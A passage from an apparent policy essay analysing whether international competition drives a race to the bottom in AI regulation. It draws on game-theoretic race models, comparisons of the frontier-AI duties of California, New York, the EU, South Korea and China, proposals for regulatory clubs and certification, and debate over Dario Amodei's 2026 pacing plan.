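A is $1 billion better off with lax rules whatever B does. It gets $6 billion instead of $5 billion if B is strict, and $3 billion instead of $2 billion if B is lax. B reasons the same way, so even sensible, honest governments would both choose lax rules. Each then gets $3 billion, although each would have had $5 billion if both had been strict.

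With the added risk of an accident that crosses borders, each country faces an expected loss of $3 billion if either is lax.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 5, 5 | −1, 3 |
| **A is lax** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is strict, A now prefers to be strict too, because 5 is better than 3. But if B is lax, the danger exists anyway, and A loses less by also being lax. The two countries could both end up with strict rules or both with lax ones, depending on what each expects of the other.

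A does better with strict rules if p × C is greater than 1, where p is the chance that B will be strict and C is the accident's expected cost to A in billions. When C is 3, p must be more than one in three. When C is 0.5, A chooses lax rules even if it is certain that B will be strict.

Much of the dispute is about these two numbers. When David Sacks warns that other countries "won't play by our rules", he is saying that p is low, while Abiri is saying that C is high. A government that wanted strict rules abroad could therefore try to raise its rivals' estimate of either number, by making its own conduct easier to check or by persuading them that the danger is real.

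### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

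If nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if that figure is above 1.

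With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance of disaster to zero. If the two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance rises from 50 to about 67 percent. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

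In this model, politicians who describe a Chinese victory as a catastrophe are pushing e, the level of enmity between teams, towards 1. Public leaderboards show everyone who is close behind. The Gulf states and Singapore matter less, because hosting another team's data centre does not add a team. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that one winner takes everything and that safety precautions always slow a team down, and their model contains no regulator.

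*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when regulating a race between AI developers helps. In its model, careful developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Reckless ones move at a higher speed, s, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well.

When the prize is close, the group does better with everyone reckless only if the extra speed outweighs the risk, which happens when s × (1 − p) is greater than 1. The group should therefore prefer everyone to be careful when p is above 1 − 1/s. But developers left to themselves become careful only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), a much higher threshold. The 3 arises because a reckless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a reckless one, while a careful developer wins half against a careful rival and nothing against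 a reckless one. Across the two cases, recklessness wins three times as much before counting speed and setbacks.

If recklessness makes developers 50 percent faster, there are three zones:

- When the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, recklessness is best for the group, and regulation does harm by delaying the benefits.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, the group would be better off safe, but developers choose to be reckless. Regulation helps here.
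- Above 78 percent, developers are careful anyway, and regulation changes nothing.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this result. Sacks could say that the risk is low and that rules waste time. But if Abiri is right that good rules barely slow developers, regulation would help across a much wider range of risk. If recklessness makes a developer only 10 percent faster, that range runs from 9 to 70 percent.

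Nobody knows the true risk, and Han and colleagues built the model because they lacked data on the race. Their results change when the prize is distant. Careful developers then do better on their own, and under some conditions society gains from encouraging more risk. They advise regulators to work out how near the prize is before choosing a rule.

### Why rivalry might help

Defenders of regulatory competition reply that a single worldwide rule could be wrong everywhere at once. The EU and California chose different compute thresholds. If one threshold works badly, the other government's experience will help show why. Abiri's own example of the British financial sandbox supports this view, because more than fifty countries adopted the idea after one regulator tried it.

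Rivals can also compete to be trusted. Dubai's financial centre added AI rules because foreign clients expected them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" among companies, in which one developer's good practice pushes others to adopt it. When new employees join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei acknowledges that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such a company draws its rivals into a race to advance AI as well as a race to improve safety. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

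Governments can safely learn from their rivals' mistakes when those mistakes are small and visible. If Korea's labels for AI-generated images annoy people and don't work, other governments can see that and try something else. This approach is dangerous for biological weapons, because a failure in one country would also harm the countries that were watching. The need to keep clients' trust also does less to protect standards when failures are hidden. Clients can avoid a hub that loses their records, but they may never find out that a developer skipped a safety test.

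### Pollution and labour standards

Researchers have looked for races to the bottom in other fields for decades. A review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, cited by Abiri, found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. If strict rules drive away little business, a government has little reason to weaken them. The political scientist David Konisky studied how American states enforced federal pollution laws. He found that states followed the states they competed with for investment towards both stricter and looser enforcement.

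Evidence on labour standards gives more support to the view that competition lowers standards. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati studied developing countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that when standards fell in some countries, they tended to fall in others too. The effect was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, which a government can keep in place while it stops sending inspectors.

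Counting AI statutes could miss the damage if competition weakens enforcement rather than the laws themselves. The EU's AI Office has few staff relative to its powers, and South Korea has postponed its fines. Competition may explain some of this, but new regulators are often short of staff, and grace periods are common.

### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

The EU's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems is the most prominent case of a government loosening its AI rules. The official reason was that the technical standards were late, and the timing supports this. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, and they missed that date months before the Commission proposed the delay. A company can comply without standards, but it has to guess what a regulator will accept.

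Late standards cannot explain everything, however. The same package loosened duties on staff training and registration, which did not depend on the missing standards. In February 2025, in the same week that Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, the Commission announced that it would drop its proposed AI Liability Directive. That law would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text, a reason unrelated to technical standards.

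Lawmakers kept the duties on frontier developers on schedule and added new bans. This suggests that fear of rivals did not drive the whole policy, since those duties would have been an obvious target. A less flattering explanation for keeping them is that few European companies build frontier models, so the duties had fewer European opponents.

The missing standards probably made some delay hard to avoid, while competition made politicians more willing to grant a long one and to remove other duties too. The Commission would have had a much weaker case for postponement if the standards had been ready on time. Even with the standards late, it might have asked for six months instead of sixteen without the worry about American and Chinese companies.

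Abiri reports that British ministers delayed a general AI bill partly because they worried that prescriptive rules might discourage investment.

### California and New York

California had more to lose from strict rules than almost any other jurisdiction, because so many frontier developers are based there. Its first attempt at such rules fits the race-to-the-bottom theory. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI had warned that engineers might leave the state.

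In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law bars retaliation against employees who warn of serious dangers.

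New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, shortly after President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

New York's legislature had passed a much stronger bill in June. It would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90 percent and brought the text close to California's. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the two states, but critics could equally say that a stricter state had weakened its rules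 to match a looser one.

Even so, neither state had any law of this kind in 2023. Frightening events seem to have done at least as much to tighten rules as competition did to loosen them. According to the legal research group LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan cited the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model to explain her support for a federal frontier safety bill. In terms of the second payoff table, the announcement raised her estimate of C.

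### Frontier duties compared

The table covers duties on the most capable models as of December 2026, except that New York's row describes its law as of January 2027. The EU's row combines the AI Act with the voluntary Code of Practice, which supplies the deadlines and most of the detail on testing.

| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | Published safety plan | Incident reports | Outside testing | Maximum penalty |
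|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | None; classified hacking tests identify covered models | No duty | No general duty | Voluntary government access; auditors under the September accord | None |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶; heaviest duties above $500m revenue | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty; the plan must explain any use of outside assessors | $1m per violation |
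| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶, with revenue above $500m | Yes | 72 hours | No duty | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| European Union | More than 10²⁵, with exceptions | Goes to the AI Office; a public summary in some cases | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators in most cases; the AI Office can also test | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ | No; results go to the ministry | No fixed deadline; developers must monitor and respond to incidents | No duty | ₩30m, after a grace period |
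| China | None; public services that could influence opinion | No; the assessment goes to the regulator | General cybersecurity rules | The regulator reviews a service before registering it | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

Japan, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have no binding duties specific to frontier models. They had none in 2023 either, so they have not lowered their standards in this area, but their example may have made other governments more cautious about imposing such duties.

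California, New York and South Korea all set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and both American states rely on published plans. Publishing a plan costs a developer little, so a rival state can offer little advantage by not requiring one. Outside testing is more expensive and intrusive, and only the EU and China include much of it in their rules. Fines vary even more. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is about $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

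China's rules are strict about what a chatbot tells the public, but they do not require a developer to check whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon. Abiri is right that China is no "wild west", but Americans who want to match its strictness on catastrophic risk would find fairly few rules to copy.

California, the EU and South Korea imposed stricter binding duties on frontier developers in late 2026 than in 2023. Competition has not eliminated these duties, but it has probably kept them weaker than they would otherwise have been, as the cuts to the New York bill suggest. Models also became far more dangerous in those three years, so the rules could have fallen further behind the risks even as they became stricter.

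### Clubs and certificates

A club of like-minded states could agree on common rules and give members benefits that outsiders lack, such as chips or easier access to each other's markets. The economist William Nordhaus made a similar proposal for climate policy in 2015 and calculated that even a small tariff on outsiders could hold a large club together.

In the first payoff table, suppose a strict country limits imports from a lax one, which costs the lax country $2 billion and earns the strict one nothing. If B is strict, A now gets only $4 billion by being lax and prefers to be strict. But if B is lax, A gets $2 billion by being strict and $3 billion by being lax, so it still prefers to be lax. A club of strict countries therefore needs several important members from the start. For frontier AI, it would need the United States, whose government opposes burdensome rules abroad. Pax Silica,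 the American-led chip alliance, resembles a club but sets no safety standard for models.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more formal version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify jurisdictions instead of companies by checking whether each government enforces minimum standards on its developers. Member countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and would restrict exports of chips and other inputs to them. A company could no longer escape the rules by moving to a lax country, because it would lose its customers.

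Efforts to curb money laundering offer some evidence that this can work. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with suspicion. The UAE joined the list in 2022, tightened its enforcement and came off it in 2024. A Gulf hub that wants foreign customers might respond to a poor AI certificate the same way.

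The scheme would be much weaker against large countries. The task force has criticised the United States for letting people hide who owns companies, but has never put it on the grey list. An AI body would find it equally hard to refuse a certificate to the United States or China, where nearly all frontier models come from. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether an imported car or software relied on uncertified AI. And governments could use certificates to protect their own companies, as exporters often complain they do with product standards.

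### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The most detailed proposal of late 2026 came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who in September called for outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The second step is a kind of club, and Amodei warned that some forms of it would need government support because they raise legal difficulties. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product.

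According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders 2026), Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. Sacks told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, since "you guys are the frontier". His reply does not account for the first payoff table, in which a side that is strict alone loses business to the other.

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for American legislation with five parts:

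1. Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
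4. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. Government and industry would pace the frontier, so that safety work could keep up with new abilities.

Federal law would mostly set minimum standards that states could exceed. A company that complied could still be sued if it carelessly caused harm. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic also voluntarily delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day version of the waiting period.

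*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of that column.

Sacks had made a more specific version of the charge in October, about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill's threshold was 10²⁵ operations. Sacks conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His warning has merit, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. A higher threshold,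 however, would miss some frontier models. Adding a revenue test, as California did, would spare most start-ups.

People well to the left of Sacks share the worry about capture. In a *New Republic* column, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's own proposal from earlier in 2026 gives some support to this worry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal spelled out the override of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the institutions that would do the assessments. A company that wrote such a law would benefit from the override immediately, before anyone had defined the company's duties.

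Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits Amodei's plan less well. Captured rules usually burden newcomers, but the waiting period would bind companies with much stronger models than before and give those behind them time to catch up. Amodei also opposes a broad override of state laws. The charge applies better to the testing requirements, because a company with hundreds of safety researchers can meet them more easily than a new rival can. The government could also reward friends through its power to block models. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent that, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

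The same forecasters think the plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty.

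Lifland also argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. An American law could remove the pressure that American companies put on one another, but not the pressure between Washington and Beijing, and no American regulator could embed an evaluator in a Chinese company without China's consent. Amodei favours talks with China alongside continued chip controls, which would slow Chinese developers even without an agreement. The two policies may conflict, because a government that is losing access to chips has less reason to trust an offer of mutual restraint.
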